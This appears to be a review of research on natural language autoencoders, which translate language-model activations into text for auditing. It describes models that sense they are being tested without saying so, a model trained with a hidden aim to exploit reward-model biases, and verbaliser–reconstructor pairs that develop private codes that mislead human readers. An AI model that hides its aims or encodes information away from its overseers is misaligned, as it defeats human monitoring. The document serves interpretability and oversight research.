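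The researchers could also test an explanation by editing it. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from each version and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence than a reconstruction score, because it depends on what the model did next.

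Much of the interest in NLAs comes from their potential to reveal suspicions that a model doesn't voice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, reports signs that Claude knew it was being tested in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. These percentages depend on the rule that a run counts if the explanation for at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentions testing. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. But in a blackmail scenario it detected less awareness than the model expressed openly, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat it only as a way to compare conditions.

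They also had an AI investigator look for the hidden aim of a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never got a model to report this kind of aim. Without access to the training data, the investigator found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one. However, the verbaliser was a copy of the misaligned model, so it started with some information about the aim. The explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models.

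### Better reconstruction with more invention

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reran the training on three open models and used a language model to check every claim against the source text. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and writing faults increased. An index combining the two had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with the variance explained. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't prove that better reconstruction requires more invention, and Lek and colleagues leave the question open. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted.

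One source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then offers two other names. All three would mislead a reader, but the explanation still conveys that the text is giving somebody's real name, which probably helps the reconstructor.

Lek and colleagues also found that some accurate information earns nothing. The NLA code scales every activation and every reconstruction to length 1. The squared distance between an activation *h* and a guess *u* is then 2 − 2(*h* · *u*), which is smallest when they point the same way. An explanation usually fits many activations. If their average is *m*, the lowest expected error any guess can achieve is

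lowest expected error = 2 − 2 × length of *m*

The lowest possible error depends only on the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average has length 0, so the lowest error is 2. An explanation that narrows the direction to east or west rules out half the possibilities, but those two also average to 0. The lowest error is still 2, so the verbaliser gains nothing by including this information.

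Their fix, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, an explanation that narrows the answer to east or west lets the reconstructor pick east, so the explanation now earns a reward. The table compares the two methods on the same models.

| Model | Training | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing faults per explanation |
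|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Original | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 8B | Original | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA makes up less with little loss of accuracy, but most of its claims still lack support. It isn't clear why it makes up less. The argument about averages explains why the original reward misses some information, but not why it would encourage falsehoods, and the new reward doesn't check claims against the text either.

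### Private conventions

Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they can develop meanings that nobody else shares. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested for this in a small artificial setting, where stories and market scenes were generated from templates and the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the pair developed what Dingeto calls private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relied on. In a made-up example, the verbaliser might write "the buyer paid in silver" whenever the seller was a baker, however the buyer actually paid. The reconstructor would learn to read "silver" as "baker" and could then reconstruct the activation very accurately from a false statement.

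Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbaliser. In the parts of the explanations that carried codes, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, reordering them and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. But those changes preserve what the explanation claims, so a code based on the claims would survive them. For example, if saying that the customer paid in silver were code for "baker", the paraphrase "Silver was what the customer paid with" would still mean "baker".

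No reconstruction score can rule such codes out, as Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves in one line. Suppose the verbaliser swaps "Paris" and "Rome" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading:

reconstructor(swap back(swap(explanation))) = reconstructor(explanation)

The scores stay the same, but every human reader gets the wrong city. The proof shows only that this could happen. When Denamganaï exchanged the reconstructors of two released NLAs, he found no sign of a private code in the NLA for Qwen but some sign of one in the NLA for Gemma. Fine-tuning on Claude's guesses and penalizing drift from them presumably help keep words near their ordinary meanings.

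Dingeto found a different weakness in a released NLA for Qwen. Changing a specific claim to a false alternative noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses a lot, so the true share is higher, but the reconstruction evidently depends mostly on the overall topic. Many of the specifics seem not to have been in the activation.

Dingeto's repair, RECAP, trains the model being explained to keep chosen facts easy for simple classifiers to read from its activations. In the artificial setting, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, 44% of the words a verbaliser reported were in the text, up from 6%. A separate classifier was much more reliable than the verbaliser, so Dingeto recommends using it to check the explanations. The method covers only facts chosen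 in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires further training.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a philosophical objection that would hold even if the codes disappeared. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first lists apologetic words that set off the state, such as "sorry", and the second claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second could then be missing or wrong without making the reconstruction worse, even though it is the part readers want when they are trying to learn what the model is doing.

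They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which a Claude model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second shows how the model got there, and it might not get a higher reconstruction score.

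Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that the reward favours truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting false but related claims also hurt more than deleting unrelated ones, which would be expected if the reconstructor only needed claims to be close to the topic. The deleted claims were also all about the text rather than what the model was doing. Šekrst and Geld interpret the results on test awareness similarly. Some internal state does track whether a prompt comes from a test, but it could represent artificial-looking formatting rather than a belief about being tested.

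Changing the rabbit to a mouse changed both the reconstruction and the rhyme, so the objection goes too far if it implies that the second part never matters. Šekrst and Geld accept this and build their main proposal on it. They would edit the part that describes the state's role, check whether the reconstruction changes, and if it does, use the difference to test the model's behaviour. They would also print the two parts separately and mark untested descriptions as hypotheses.

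Denamganaï tested a similar distinction on about 95 real conversations for each of two models. A reader used an explanation to rank a true description of the conversation against eight others. Scores were scaled so that 0% matches the result with an explanation from the wrong conversation and 100% is a perfect ranking. When the eight came from other conversations, readers of Qwen's explanations or activations scored 58% to 74%. When the eight were copies of the true description with one or two details changed, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The language model scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

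It may be unfair to expect a single activation to contain every detail of a conversation. A second test avoids this problem by using information known to be in the activation. A hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer, and a simple classifier could tell from the activation whether it had. The verbaliser's explanations never mentioned the hint.

Karvonen and colleagues found much the same gap in their study of surprising behaviour. An AI investigator with an NLA was no better at predicting which edits to a prompt would change a model's response than one that only read the conversation. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the feature did cause the behaviour, they said so only 0.6% of the time.

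### When longer training hurts

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging over 12 runs. Every score rose steeply in the first 100 steps. After that, the reward kept rising but two scores fell, one for identifying the period in which a passage of prose was written and one for mentioning a method the model could plausibly have used to solve a maths problem when it had to answer at once. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that whatever helps reconstruction most takes up space in the explanation, pushing out things an auditor would rather know.

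Qwen judged an author's age, native language or historical period more accurately from NLA explanations than from the text itself, with almost every wording of the question. The explanations revealed knowledge that the model had but couldn't readily report.

Bazzani and Mossing improved most of their scores by giving the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. To reduce false claims, they had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the explanations for accuracy and added the grade to the reward. When they used the grades throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with grades described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Using the grades only in the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate with little added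 vagueness.

None of this helped show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspect activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's classifier suggests they contain some, at least in the two models it was tested on.

### What the reward pays for, and what people still decide

Reconstruction rewards words that help one particular reconstructor rebuild an activation, and quoting the input text can help it do so. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens before each activation, with no explanation, and it explained 64% of the variance. That is within the range Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report for their NLAs, though the models differ. A verbaliser that received activations from 12 positions copied 11 tokens in a row on average, compared with about three for the ordinary verbaliser.

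So a verbaliser can learn to convey more of what is in an activation without anyone judging its explanations, and the audits show that this is useful. The words still get their meaning from people, through the human text used in pretraining and the guesses Claude was prompted to write. Researchers chose the prompt for those guesses, which suggests features such as genre, grammar and tone. They also chose the layer, the length limit and how far the verbaliser may drift from its starting point.

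People also decide what counts as a good explanation. Lek and colleagues check claims against the source text, so they would mark a correct report of the model's unvoiced suspicion as unsupported, along with the invented names. The judge in Bazzani and Mossing's repair was told to give no credit for claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them. Its grades therefore reward the verbaliser for accurately describing the text, which an auditor can already read.
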